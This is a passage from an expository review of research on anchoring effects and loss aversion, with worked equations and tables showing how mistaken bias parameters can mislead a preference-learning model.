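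The average also compares two anchors with each other, while a learner usually needs an estimate of how far one anchor moved someone's answer from what it would otherwise have been. Legal research gives an idea of the difference. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies of decisions such as damages and prison terms. The average effect was d = 0.91 in studies without a control group and 0.58 in studies with one. Some of that gap would be expected if high and low anchors pull in opposite directions.

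### Which anchors work

Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects, or none, for random numbers, for numbers from a different dimension (such as a length before a price), and for incidental anchors, which people happen to see but never compare with the answer. A designer can therefore probably ignore a timestamp in the corner of a rating screen, but not a suggested price or another user's score.

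Comparisons across published studies are weakened by the fact that a study with random anchors may also differ from other studies in many other ways. A metastudy avoids this problem by varying many design features within one large experiment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes a preregistered metastudy with 1,968 participants.

| Feature | Result in the metastudy |
|---|---|
| Cognitive load (a second task that occupies the mind) | Larger effect |
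| More extreme anchors | Larger effect |
| Debiasing | Smaller effect |
| Less diagnostic anchors (ones that say less about the answer) | Smaller effect |
| Greater subjective knowledge of the topic | Smaller effect |
| Incentives | Little or no difference |
| Precise instead of round anchors | Little or no difference |
| Telling people which side of the anchor the answer is on | Little or no difference |
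| A page break between anchor and estimate | Little or no difference |

*50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that covers both projects, reports that the metastudy and the meta-analysis agree about the effects of anchor extremity, cognitive load, knowledge, debiasing and anchors from other dimensions. They disagree about incentives, which go with weaker anchoring in the published studies in the meta-analysis but made little difference in the metastudy's experiment. The experiment is the better guide here, because researchers who pay for accuracy may also tend to use random anchors or more familiar questions, and those choices could explain the weaker anchoring in the meta-analysis. Designers therefore have little reason to count on removing the bias by paying raters.

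The result for cognitive load is less secure than the agreement suggests. Röseler and co-workers (2024) repeated well-known studies of load, forewarning and the enjoyment of thinking, with 657 participants in total. They found anchoring again, but none of the three factors changed its strength.

### Anchored prices

Stated prices matter more to a preference learner than guesses about rivers, because they are direct evidence of what people want. In the best-known experiment on stated prices, from 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard and a box of chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their Social Security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay.

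The students had a reason to state truthfully the most they would pay. If the experimenters selected a student's stated maximum to count, they drew a random price and sold the student the product at that price if it was below the maximum. Overstating the maximum therefore risked paying too much, and understating it risked missing a bargain. Even so, students in the top fifth of Social Security digits offered two to three and a half times as much as students in the bottom fifth. Each student's prices still looked sensible relative to one another, as one would expect if a single anchor shifted them all.

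Bergman and colleagues found a similar effect in Sweden in 2010, but Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found none for any of their six products in 2012. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), Yoon, Fong and Dimoka reran the experiment with variations to try to explain the conflict.

| Study | Participants | Source of the anchor | Top fifth's average price divided by bottom fifth's |
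|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | Social Security number | 2.16 to 3.46 |
| Bergman and colleagues | 116 | Social Security number | 2.11 to 2.68 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 | Random number | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first study | 116 | Either | 1.26 to 1.81 |

In their first study, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average stated price by 19 cents. The increase was 23 cents in the second study and 26 cents in the third. Pooling the first two studies with the earlier experiments gave an estimate of 23 cents. Across all the studies, the average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27, which means the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices.

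The variations didn't explain the conflict. The anchoring effect didn't clearly depend on whether the anchor came from a Social Security number or a shuffled deck of cards, whether students took part in class or in a laboratory, or what they thought the exercise was for. But the comparison of Social Security numbers with cards was imprecise. Its confidence interval includes a difference more than half as large as the effect itself, so it is very weak evidence against the finding that random anchors are weaker in general. In 1999, Chapman and Johnson found that 34% of participants in one experiment thought their Social Security number was informative about the price. People who believe this may not be treating the number as random.

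The third study is the most relevant to reward inference because each person saw a different anchor for each product, which can reverse the order of the prices they give. The effect was as strong as before. At 26 cents per dollar of anchor, an anchor of $40 on one product and $5 on another would raise the first price by about $9 relative to the second. Asking people beforehand what they had paid for similar products didn't reduce the effect.

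In *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. The effect was larger when the anchor wasn't random, and smaller when people were selling or when the anchor didn't suit the item. Financial incentives made no discernible difference, which agrees with the metastudy. Li and colleagues also found larger effects outside the laboratory, whereas the two field experiments with real payments that Yoon and colleagues cite had weak or null results. I expect this disagreement depends on what counts as "outside the laboratory", because the term covers both online surveys and market stalls.

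Anchoring of prices is probably real, but a w of about 0.2 or 0.25 is a better starting point for a model than the 0.4 to 0.8 common in trivia questions. Anchors may affect people more when they have no market price to refer to. Green and colleagues found in 1998 that higher anchors raised the amount people said they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it in steps, and stop at the first value that seems plausible, so their estimates end up at the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor.

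The selective accessibility theory explains anchoring through memory. To answer the comparison question, people consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. In one experiment, participants recognized words like "Mercedes" faster after thinking about a high average price for German cars, and words like "Golf" faster after thinking about a low one. Other researchers have since failed to replicate key results, and the metastudy's findings fit this theory less well than they fit adjustment.

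According to Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion, an anchor changes only how people use numbers. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) gives the example of estimating a giraffe's weight. A thousand pounds might seem about right, but after a small anchor it feels like a lot, so people give a lower number without imagining a smaller giraffe. The theory has difficulty explaining how long the effect lasts. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, separated the anchor from the estimate with twelve questions that used other values on the same scale. The original anchor still affected the estimate, and the most recent number had little effect.

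### Two corrections for one price

These theories matter to a modeler because they imply different corrections. Let S be the price someone states, A the anchor and U the price they would have stated without it. For insufficient adjustment, suppose every price within h dollars of U seems plausible:

S = U + h if A is above U + h

S = U − h if A is below U − h

S = A if A is anywhere in between

For selective accessibility, suppose that a share w of the evidence that comes to mind points to the anchor and the rest points to U. This gives the weighted average again:

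S = w·A + (1 − w)·U

Someone who treats the anchor as a real but noisy clue would follow the same equation, and their w would be smaller the more they already knew. This fits the metastudy's result for knowledge.

Now suppose a person says they would pay $50 for a keyboard. With h = $10 and w = 0.23, the learner can solve each equation for U:

| Anchor the person saw | U under insufficient adjustment | U under the weighted average |
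|---|---|---|
| $20 | $60 | $59 |
| $50 | Anywhere from $40 to $60 | $50 |
| $80 | $40 | $41 |
| $200 | $40 | $5 |

An experimenter who used only the $20 and $80 anchors could hardly tell the equations apart. But after a $200 anchor, one learner's estimate of what the keyboard is worth to this person is $40, and the other's is $5. A shopping assistant using the first estimate would buy them a $30 keyboard, while one using the second would not. When the stated price equals the anchor, the weighted average gives an exact value for U, while insufficient adjustment gives only a range.

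Data on prices suggest that the effect of anchoring levels off as anchors become more extreme. Yoon and colleagues found stronger anchoring when the anchors spanned a wider part of the range of prices people offered. For the chocolates in their first study, $25 was already above 91% of offers and $75 was above 99%, and the correlation between anchors and offers was only 0.12. Under insufficient adjustment, both anchors should leave most people at the top of their plausible range, whereas the weighted average predicts a difference of $11.50. Yoon and colleagues point out that selective accessibility can also level off, if people find nothing in memory to support an absurd price, so the result counts against the weighted average more than against selective accessibility.

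The metastudy found larger effects for more extreme anchors, but this doesn't distinguish between the two equations, because both predict that the effect grows until the anchor leaves the plausible range. In mock trials, absurdly high claims for damages backfired in some studies and still raised the award in others.

### Do people adjust in one direction?

If people adjust step by step, they should end up closer to the anchor when they have less time. Someone who starts at $80 and comes down $5 a second is at $65 after three seconds and $50 after six. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the process as an equation:

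adjustment = (steps completed so far) × (size of each step)

If people adjust away from an anchor in steps, and the number of steps grows with time until they stop, time pressure should strengthen anchoring. Four preregistered studies with 898 people tested this prediction. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, half of them under a time limit that cut the median duration from 266 seconds to 124. High anchors raised the estimates by almost 1,600 kilometers on average, but the time limit made no significant difference. In another, people under time pressure answered in about 4 seconds instead of 10, and anchoring was again strong, with no effect of time pressure. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

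Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current model is wrong, though they still favor some kind of adjustment, perhaps one in which people overshoot and come back. The result is strong evidence against slow adjustment in one direction, but weaker evidence against the equation with h, because that equation specifies only where people stop. If people reach the edge of the plausible range within four seconds, extra time won't change their answers.

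The other two studies changed the way people answered, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. When 290 participants marked distances between cities on a line that also showed the anchor, raising the anchor by 100 kilometers lowered their estimates by about 56 kilometers. In the last study, participants briefly saw a grid of letters and chose which of two numbers was the correct count of "b"s. A hint near the wrong number did not significantly affect their choices.

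This matters for RLHF, where people mostly choose between two answers instead of naming a number. If the result carries over to preferences, a developer could avoid much of the problem by asking for comparisons instead of prices or scores, and would not need h or w. But the result comes from a letter-counting task with 60 people, fewer than the researchers had planned for.

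## Does loss aversion hold up, and how large is it?

Economists who need a value for λ, the loss aversion coefficient, often use 2.25, the median from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study. The 25 participants were graduate students from elite universities on the American West Coast, and they made choices with no money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman didn't report the mean λ or how much it varied among the students. In 2020 Nicholas Barberis and two coauthors, whose models of stock prices need a λ, wrote that it would be prudent to base the value on many studies instead of one.

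### Two averages

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, averaged 19 estimates and got 1.31, with a lower confidence bound of 1.10. Only six of the 19 were significantly above 1.

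For a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10, the two averages fall on opposite sides of the break-even value, λ = 1.5. With β = 1 per dollar, a person with λ = 1.31 refuses the bet 28% of the time, and a person with λ = 1.955 refuses it 91% of the time. The learner described earlier starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person dislikes gambling. One refusal raises that probability to 0.78 with λ = 1.31, but only to 0.52 with λ = 1.955.

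The averages differ partly because they cover different studies. In the 2021 version of their paper, Brown and colleagues say they accepted any empirical paper that estimated λ, including studies of farmers, stock prices, television game shows and, in one case, monkeys. They used each estimate as reported. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on bets that mix gains and losses, and only if the raw data were available, which left 17 articles. They then fitted the same model to every data set.

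Averaging estimates of λ as reported can inflate the result, because λ can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of two people, one who gives losses twice the weight of gains (λ = 2) and one who does the opposite (λ = 0.5). Their average λ is 1.25, although their biases should cancel out. Averaging the logarithms gives the right answer, 1. The distortion can be large in real data. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median of the individual λs, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

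The estimate of λ also depends on the rest of the model. Take someone who is indifferent between doing nothing and a coin flip that wins $20 or loses $10. If money counts at face value, their λ is 2. If value follows Tversky and Kahneman's curve, with an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ is 2 to the power 0.88, or 1.84. Their probability weights are slightly larger for an even chance of a loss (0.45) than for an even chance of a gain (0.42), and including them lowers λ to 1.70. If the exponents for gains and losses differ, λ also depends on the unit of money. With 0.88 for gains and 0.80 for losses, this person's λ is 2.2 in dollars and 3.2 in cents. A modeler who uses a published λ therefore also needs to use the value function and probability weights it was estimated with.

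Across the literature as a whole, Brown and colleagues found that the choice of curve made little difference to the average. Estimates in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than in published ones, though the difference wasn't statistically clear. Estimates varied widely from paper to paper, and the fitted distribution suggests that the λ in a new paper could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.8. The study characteristics they examined, such as the type of participant and the type of reward, explained only 14% of the variation among estimates. Those characteristics didn't include the size of the stakes or the range of bets on offer, which critics of loss aversion think matter most.

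### The dispute over small stakes

In its simplest form, λ is a constant, so it should put people off an even bet for $5 just as it does for $500. Economists need loss aversion most to explain why people refuse small bets. The diminishing value of money can explain why someone refuses a coin flip for $50,000, but not one for $10, because $10 hardly changes anyone's wealth. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if diminishing value alone made a person always refuse a coin flip that wins $11 or loses $10, the same person would refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip no matter how large the prize. Loss aversion explains why someone would refuse the first bet but accept the second if the prize were large enough.

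It isn't clear that people do refuse small bets, though. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, cite a review of 24 studies that offered an equal chance of winning or losing the same amount, only four of which found loss aversion. Yechiam reexamined the early studies that Kahneman and Tversky had cited as support for loss aversion and concluded that its proponents had read too much into them. According to his abstract, which Collins quotes in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, people in those studies gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to smaller ones.

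Gal and Rucker (2017) argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that social scientists have kept believing in a general loss aversion despite evidence against it. Their main alternative explanation for many of the classic findings is inertia, as Collins (2019) explains in *The case against loss aversion*. Refusing a bet is also a choice to do nothing. A person with λ = 1 who values doing nothing at an extra $3 would usually refuse the coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10 as well, since it's worth only $2.50 to them. A learner that explained this refusal with a λ above 1 would then wrongly predict caution when the person chooses between two bets and neither counts as doing nothing.

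Ert and Erev (2013, *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*) tested the role of inertia by offering Israeli students an equal chance of winning or losing 10 shekels (about $2.70), in several versions. Some students saw the amount in agoras (hundredths of a shekel). Each student decided whether to play the bet and, in a separate question, chose between the bet and a certain payoff of zero. At the end, the researchers picked one problem at random and paid according to the student's choice. The table gives the share who took the bet.

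| Amount shown | "Do you want to play it?" | Choose between the bet and zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agoras | 32% | 49% |
| 10 shekels | 53% | 52% |

Loss aversion appeared only when refusing a bet meant keeping the status quo and the payoffs were stated in large numbers. The equation for λ includes neither condition. In further experiments, Ert and Erev identified four other features that encourage the same behavior: high real stakes, a safe option that also gives the best chance of coming out ahead, very attractive bets elsewhere in the list, and long sessions with difficult arithmetic and no feedback.

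The best-known defense is *Moderating Loss Aversion* by Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019), which draws on 17,720 people. Most of them came from four surveys of American households, which asked about coin flips with a possible gain of $20 or $100 and possible losses of various sizes. The median λ was 2 in every survey, and the means were between 3.3 and 3.7. Only about 5% would accept a coin flip to win or lose $20. The surveys included over 3,000 millionaires, whose median λ was also 2. A $20 loss is trivial to a millionaire, so this is good evidence against the idea that people refuse such bets because they can't afford to lose.

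Mrkva and colleagues, who defend loss aversion, found that λ varies. People with more education and relevant experience were less loss averse. The researchers also found very little loss aversion for the smallest bets. Among 360 European car buyers who considered coin flips for €6, the mean λ was just 1.12, and 52% had a λ above 1.

### How a list of bets can create loss aversion

Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss a person refused. Three of the American surveys offered a $100 gain against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Someone who accepted the first two bets and refused the third has a λ of 100/50, or 2. There are five consistent ways to answer, from refusing everything to accepting everything, and Zeif and Yechiam score them 10, 4, 2, 1.33 and 0. A person who picked one of the five at random would average 3.47 and look strongly loss averse. (The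 fourth score should be 1, because the only loss this person refuses is $100. That makes the average 3.4, which hardly changes the argument.)

Pure guessing can't explain the survey results, though. Someone who answers four questions by tossing a coin has 16 possible sets of answers, and 11 of them are inconsistent, such as accepting a $50 loss but refusing a $25 one. Mrkva and colleagues excluded only 3.2% of participants for inconsistency, so few people can have been guessing on every question. People who settle for the middle of the list are a more serious worry, because their answers look consistent. Choosing the middle gives a score of 2, the same as the median in these surveys. But the survey with $20 bets used a different list, on which choosing the middle gives 1.33, and its median was still 2.

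Zeif and Yechiam tested the effect of the list directly in six studies, each with about 400 online participants. They kept the original lists in the first study, then centered the losses on the gain and shuffled the order in the others. The last column of the table shows how the same scoring rule would score someone who picks a consistent pattern at random.

| Study | Gain | Losses | Took the even bet | Mean λ | Mean λ from random answers |
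|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $2 to $7 | 23% | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| 1 | $100 | $10 to $100 | 7% | 2.38 | 3.40 |
| 2 | $6 | $4 to $8 | 51% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 2 | $100 | $25 to $175 | 27% | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| 3 | $100 | $25 to $175 | 34% | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| 4 | $40 | $20 to $60 | 35% | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| 5 | $6, real money | $4 to $8 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 6 | $6 | $4 to $8 | 52% | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The first study reproduced the original pattern, so online participants don't fully explain the disagreement. Order affected the results for the $6 bets, where the mean λ was 1.59 when the losses rose steadily and 1.32 when they came in random order. It made no significant difference for the $100 bets.

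When the second study centered the losses, the share of people taking the even $6 bet more than doubled. Wording had a smaller effect. The mean λ for these bets was 1.00 when people accepted or rejected each bet, and 0.84 when they chose between the bet and zero.

The second study described the $100 bets as investments and the $6 bets as lotteries, so the third study used both descriptions for the $100 bets. The description made no significant difference, which suggests that the amount mattered. In the fourth study, 64% of people took an even bet for $10, 50% took one for $20 and 35% took one for $40. The fifth study used real money, and people took more risk. But they bet from an $8 balance the researchers had given them, so nobody could lose their own money.

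The sixth study measured the endowment effect, which many economists attribute to loss aversion. People asked 73% more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay for the same ticket, yet as a group they showed no loss aversion in the coin flips. The two measures correlated at only 0.17, compared with 0.55 in Mrkva and colleagues' European sample. A modeler therefore shouldn't use a λ estimated from buying and selling prices to model choices about bets.

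Zeif and Yechiam summarize their results as a mean λ of 1.16 around $40 and 1.54 around $100, with none of the usual loss aversion below $40. However, their own lists aren't neutral, as the last column shows. Losses of $25 and $175 are both $75 from $100, but the first scores 4 and the second 0.57. Random answers to the two $100 lists would average 1.37 and 1.25, so part of the 1.54 may come from the scoring. Random answers to the $6 lists would average slightly below 1.

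The choices themselves are better evidence and lead to similar conclusions. About half of people took even bets of $6 and $20. For a $40 gain, people were evenly split when the loss was about $30, which suggests a λ of about 1.3. For a $100 gain, 45% took the bet when the loss was $70, so the typical λ is a little above 1.4.

The surrounding bets seem to produce much of the apparent loss aversion. In the first study, 53% of the people who happened to see the even $6 bet before any other took it, compared with 23% of all participants. Only about 33 people saw it first, but Zeif and Yechiam found the same tendency in their other studies.

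### Range effects

In 2015, Walasek and Stewart tested whether decision by sampling could explain why the surrounding bets matter. In this theory, people judge an amount by its rank among the other amounts they have in mind. Suppose the gains in a list run from $24 to $80 in steps of $8, and the losses run from $12 to $40 in steps of $4. If an amount's weight is the share of amounts in its range that are no bigger, a $32 gain counts 2/8 because it is the second smallest of eight, and a $32 loss counts 6/8 because it is the sixth smallest. Someone offered an even chance of winning or losing $32 would behave as if λ were 3, without having any special dislike of losses. If the two ranges were swapped, the same person would behave as if λ were 1/3.

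Walasek and Stewart ran four experiments in which people accepted or refused 64 coin-flip bets. Lejarraga and Hertwig report that loss aversion emerged when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, but disappeared when the ranges were equal. They call the effect small but robust. In a later replication with British currency, about three-quarters of people were loss averse when gains had the wider range, while most people gave gains more weight than losses when losses had the wider range.

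The replication also varied whether the amounts were in pennies or pounds, and this made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that λ depends mainly on the stakes. People may judge an amount partly by the other amounts on offer, so that 32 pence seems substantial in a list of pennies. The even bet may also look worse in a list where most bets are favorable, regardless of how the separate amounts rank.

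*Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts* by Kellen, Klauer and colleagues attributes loss aversion's prominence to the assumption that it's a stable preference. If λ partly reflects the list of bets a person saw, a model that learns from their choices has to account for the whole list, much as it has to account for the anchor behind a stated price. A λ estimated from a list with large gains and small losses will be too high for a setting where gains and losses are similar in size.

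### Frequent feedback and risky investments

Some evidence for loss aversion comes from investment decisions rather than lists of coin flips. A risky investment with a good average return often loses money over a day but less often over a decade, so a loss-averse investor who checks it daily should find it less attractive than one who checks it once a decade. Economists call this myopic loss aversion.

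Gneezy and Potters designed the standard experiment in 1997. In each of nine rounds, participants receive 100 units of experimental money and decide how much to invest. The investment has a one-third chance of earning 250% and a two-thirds chance of losing everything. Some participants decide and see their results every round, while others do so every three rounds.

With λ applied to gains and losses at face value, investing 100 units for one round is worth:

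(1/3) × 250 − λ × (2/3) × 100 = 83.3 − 66.7λ

This is positive only if λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds, the person loses 300 units only if all three go badly, which has a probability of 8/27. The other possible results are gains of 50, 400 and 750, with probabilities of 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27. Judged as a package, the three rounds are worth:

138.9 − 88.9λ

This is positive if λ is below about 1.56. So someone with λ = 1.4 refuses the investment when looking at one round at a time but accepts it when looking at three together.

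Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger ran this experiment and five variations with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria (*The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, 2024). Some variations used a gain of 25% and a loss of 10%, because an earlier study by Beshears and colleagues had not found the effect with more realistic returns. Others let earnings compound or extended the game to 30 rounds. People who decided every three rounds invested more in all six conditions, with effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.45. In the most realistic condition, which combined smaller returns, compounding and 30 rounds, they invested 12 percentage points more of their balance.

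This is strong evidence that people judge an investment by its separate gains and losses. Someone who cared only about final wealth would have little reason to invest less when reports came more often. But the experiment doesn't measure λ, and the group with less frequent reports also had to commit for three rounds at a time, which may by itself encourage longer-term thinking.

The simple equation gives a rough idea of the λ values involved. A person with λ = 1 invests either way and a person with λ = 2.25 refuses either way, so the difference must come from people with values in between. Adding curvature and probability weighting shifts the thresholds, and Schwaiger and colleagues calculate that the effect should occur at λ = 1.6.

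The result is hard to explain if small losses never weigh more than gains, because 100 units were worth only €0.25 in the original version. One explanation, based on Ert and Erev's result with agoras, is that a loss of 100 units may feel larger than a loss of 25 cents.

### Which value to assume

A modeler who needs an average λ for choices about money can start from these values:

| Situation | Reasonable starting value |
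|---|---|
| Similar-sized gains and losses up to about $20 | 1 |
| Around $40 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Around $100 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Accept-or-reject lists where gains are mostly larger than losses | About 2 |
| Stakes and list unknown | 1.8, with anything from 0.9 to 3.8 plausible |

The first three rows rely heavily on Zeif and Yechiam's online participants, most of whom were answering hypothetical questions. The last row shows the middle of the distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted. By that distribution, 2.25 is well within the plausible range for a single study, but it is too high as an average because it lies above their whole interval for the mean. All of these figures are averages, and some people give gains more weight than losses.

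A λ that grows with the stakes also requires a different equation. If gains count at face value, the table implies that losing $20 feels like −20, losing $40 like about −50 and losing $100 like about −145. This curve gets steeper as losses grow, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's gets flatter.

The value of an extra dollar falls too slowly as total wealth grows to produce this steepening. If the value of wealth is its square root, a $100 loss weighs 1.5 times as much as a $100 gain only for someone whose total wealth is about $140. A modeler would need either a curve over gains and losses themselves or a λ that depends on the size of the loss.

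In the example of the person who refuses a bet to win $15 or lose $10, the stakes are small enough that λ = 1 is the best single guess. But a learner that fixes λ at 1 would put the chance that the person dislikes gambling at 0.92 after one refusal. If it instead gave λ = 1 a probability of 0.8 and λ = 2 a probability of 0.2, it would put that chance at 0.79.

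## Do people differ too much for one parameter value?

An average λ of 1 for small bets could mean that most people give gains and losses equal weight, or that half have a λ of 2 and half a λ of 0.5, which average to 1 on a log scale. A learner that assumes λ = 1 for everyone would do well in the first case and badly in the second.

### Loss tolerance in the United States

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, estimated λ for individuals in three representative surveys of Americans, with 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake. In the simplest question, 1,000 adults chose between nothing and a coin flip that wins $10 or loses $12. If money counts at face value, only someone with λ below 0.83 should accept the flip. Such a person is loss tolerant, meaning they weigh losses less than gains.

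Sixty percent of the adults accepted the bet, but only 28% of 437 University of Pittsburgh students did in a nearly identical survey. A group of 87 economists had forecast 31% for the students, which was close, and 30% for the public. Only 10% of the economists said they would accept the bet.

A general taste for gambling doesn't explain the result, because the public was more cautious than the students when there was nothing to lose. Among the public, 39% preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students.

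Careless answers can't fully explain it either, because random noise can't push the acceptance rate past 50% for a bet that people see as bad. But noise probably contributes. The odds made little difference to participants with low scores on reasoning tests, who accepted 74% of the favorable bets that included a possible loss and 60% of the unfavorable ones. Participants with high scores accepted 65% and 35%.

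Chapman and colleagues used an adaptive questionnaire with 20 questions to separate λ from ordinary caution. It starts by treating every λ from 0.1 to 4.5 as equally plausible. It then picks the question whose answer should be most informative, updates the plausibilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats. People who accept unfavorable bets get worse ones, which a fixed list might not include. Almost 40% of the public accepted at least one bet with a possible loss more than double the possible gain. An estimated 57% of the public had a λ below 1, compared with 32% of the students. A third of the public had a λ below 0.57, and a third had one above 1.23.

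These results are hard to reconcile with Mrkva and colleagues' surveys, in which only about 5% of Americans would take an even coin flip for $20. The other bets on offer may explain part of the difference, since most of Mrkva and colleagues' lists had no loss larger than the gain. It may also matter that Chapman and colleagues gave people a balance to bet with, so nobody could lose their own money. They tested a model in which people treat every outcome as a gain because of this balance, and it predicted 59% of choices, compared with 74% for the standard model. The students also had a balance, so it can't explain the gap between them and the public. But it may have made both groups more willing to bet, so I trust the exact share of people who are loss tolerant less than the finding that people differ widely.

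Differences between people last to some extent. Chapman and colleagues repeated their survey after about six months and found a correlation of 0.38 between people's two λ estimates. Of those who were loss tolerant the first time, 71% were loss tolerant again, compared with 54% of everyone in the second round. Loss-tolerant people also gambled more recently and held more of their financial assets in stocks, though the link with stocks was statistically clear only among people with at least $1,000 in assets. A λ one standard deviation higher went with a gambling score about 0.12 standard deviations lower. This link shows that the questionnaire measures something real, but it is too weak to predict whether a particular person gambles.

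### One accepted bet, with the wrong λ

Suppose a person with λ = 0.8 cares only about money and accepts the coin flip that wins $10 or loses $12. They value the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 12 = +$0.20. At β = 1 per dollar, the chance that they accept is 0.55.

A learner that assumes λ = 2 calculates a value of 5 − 12 = −$7 and a chance of about 0.001. To get back to 0.55, it has to suppose that the person gets another $7.20 of value from the bet, perhaps because they enjoy gambling. If the learner starts with two equally plausible rewards, one with this enjoyment and one without, a single accepted bet has these effects:

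| Assumed λ | Chance of accepting if only money matters | Chance of accepting if gambling adds $7.20 | Posterior for enjoying gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | over 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.55 | over 0.99 |

The learner with λ = 2 now assigns a probability close to 1 to an enjoyment that doesn't exist. An assistant that relied on this inference would value the same coin flip at −1 + 7.20 = +$6.20 and take it for the person, who would lose a dollar on average. An assistant that used the person's actual λ and counted only their money would decline the flip.

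Declining a bet that the person would have accepted makes sense only if loss tolerance is a mistake. Chapman and colleagues lean toward that view, because loss-tolerant people had fewer financial assets and had been through more financial shocks, such as unemployment. But they note that the losses may have come first and made people loss-tolerant.

A question with no possible loss would show that the learner is wrong. If gambling itself were worth $7.20 to the person, a 50% chance of $15 would be worth $14.70 to them (the average payout of $7.50 plus $7.20), and they would almost never choose a sure $5.90 instead. But most of the public chose the $5.90, and 89% of loss-tolerant people were risk averse according to the questionnaire.

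### Strong effects with useless individual scores

A modeler might respond by measuring each user's biases separately. For some biases the reliability paradox makes this nearly impossible, even when the average effect is large. Hedge and colleagues give a formula for reliability. Leaving out changes that affect everyone between sessions, it is:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

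The numerator is smaller when people are more alike. For example, suppose the average weight on an anchor is w = 0.40 and the measurement error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Standard deviation of people's true w | Average w divided by standard deviation of scores | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The effect is easier to detect when people barely differ, but the individual scores are then almost worthless.

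Hedge and colleagues found an extreme case in a task that uses large letters made up of smaller ones. People name the large letter faster, and the average advantage was similar in both sessions, yet the reliability of individual scores was zero. Reliability was higher for the Stroop effect, at 0.60 and 0.66 in two studies, but each person had to complete 720 trials. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes improved versions of such tasks that gave reliable scores in under 100 trials.

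Anchoring looks like another bad case. Röseler and colleagues collected 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered at least two anchored questions, and scored how strongly each answer followed its anchor. The average anchoring effect was large (g = 0.7), but the mean correlation between a person's scores on different questions was only 0.126. How closely someone follows the anchor on one question therefore barely predicts how closely they follow it on another.

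Asking more questions raises reliability. With k questions and an average correlation r between them, the reliability of the total score is:

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A test with six anchoring questions, the median in these studies, has a reliability of 0.46. Reaching 0.8 would take 28 questions. Even this estimate assumes that the small correlation between questions reflects susceptibility to anchors, which is doubtful. In most of the few studies with high correlations, the people who seemed susceptible simply gave higher numbers. If all the anchors are high, anyone who tends to guess high will look anchored.

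Röseler and colleagues left out experiments in which people give their own estimate, then see someone else's and revise. How far people move toward the advice does seem to be a reliable trait, but their first estimate acts as a second anchor. So a shopping site that recorded the prices a user gave before and after a suggestion could learn how much weight that user puts on suggestions, but not how susceptible they are to anchors in general.

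### Tasks, ages and countries

Willingness to take risks has the same problem when researchers measure it with games and bets. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin. The average correlation between behavioral measures, such as choosing lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that may burst, was 0.08. For questionnaires about attitudes to risk, it was 0.20. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, the average correlation with their earlier results was 0.46 for behavioral measures and 0.68 for questionnaires. A general factor, which combined what the measures had in common, had a correlation of 0.85 with its earlier value, but it explained little or nothing of how people behaved in the tasks.

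In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave the same participants six tasks and found that the parameters of prospect theory were no steadier across tasks than the choices themselves. The median loss aversion parameter, λ, was 1.36 and 1.64 in two sets of lotteries but 0.43 in a card game. A person's rank on a parameter in one task barely predicted their rank in another, with correlations of at most 0.12. The same people can therefore look mostly loss averse or mostly loss tolerant, depending on the task.

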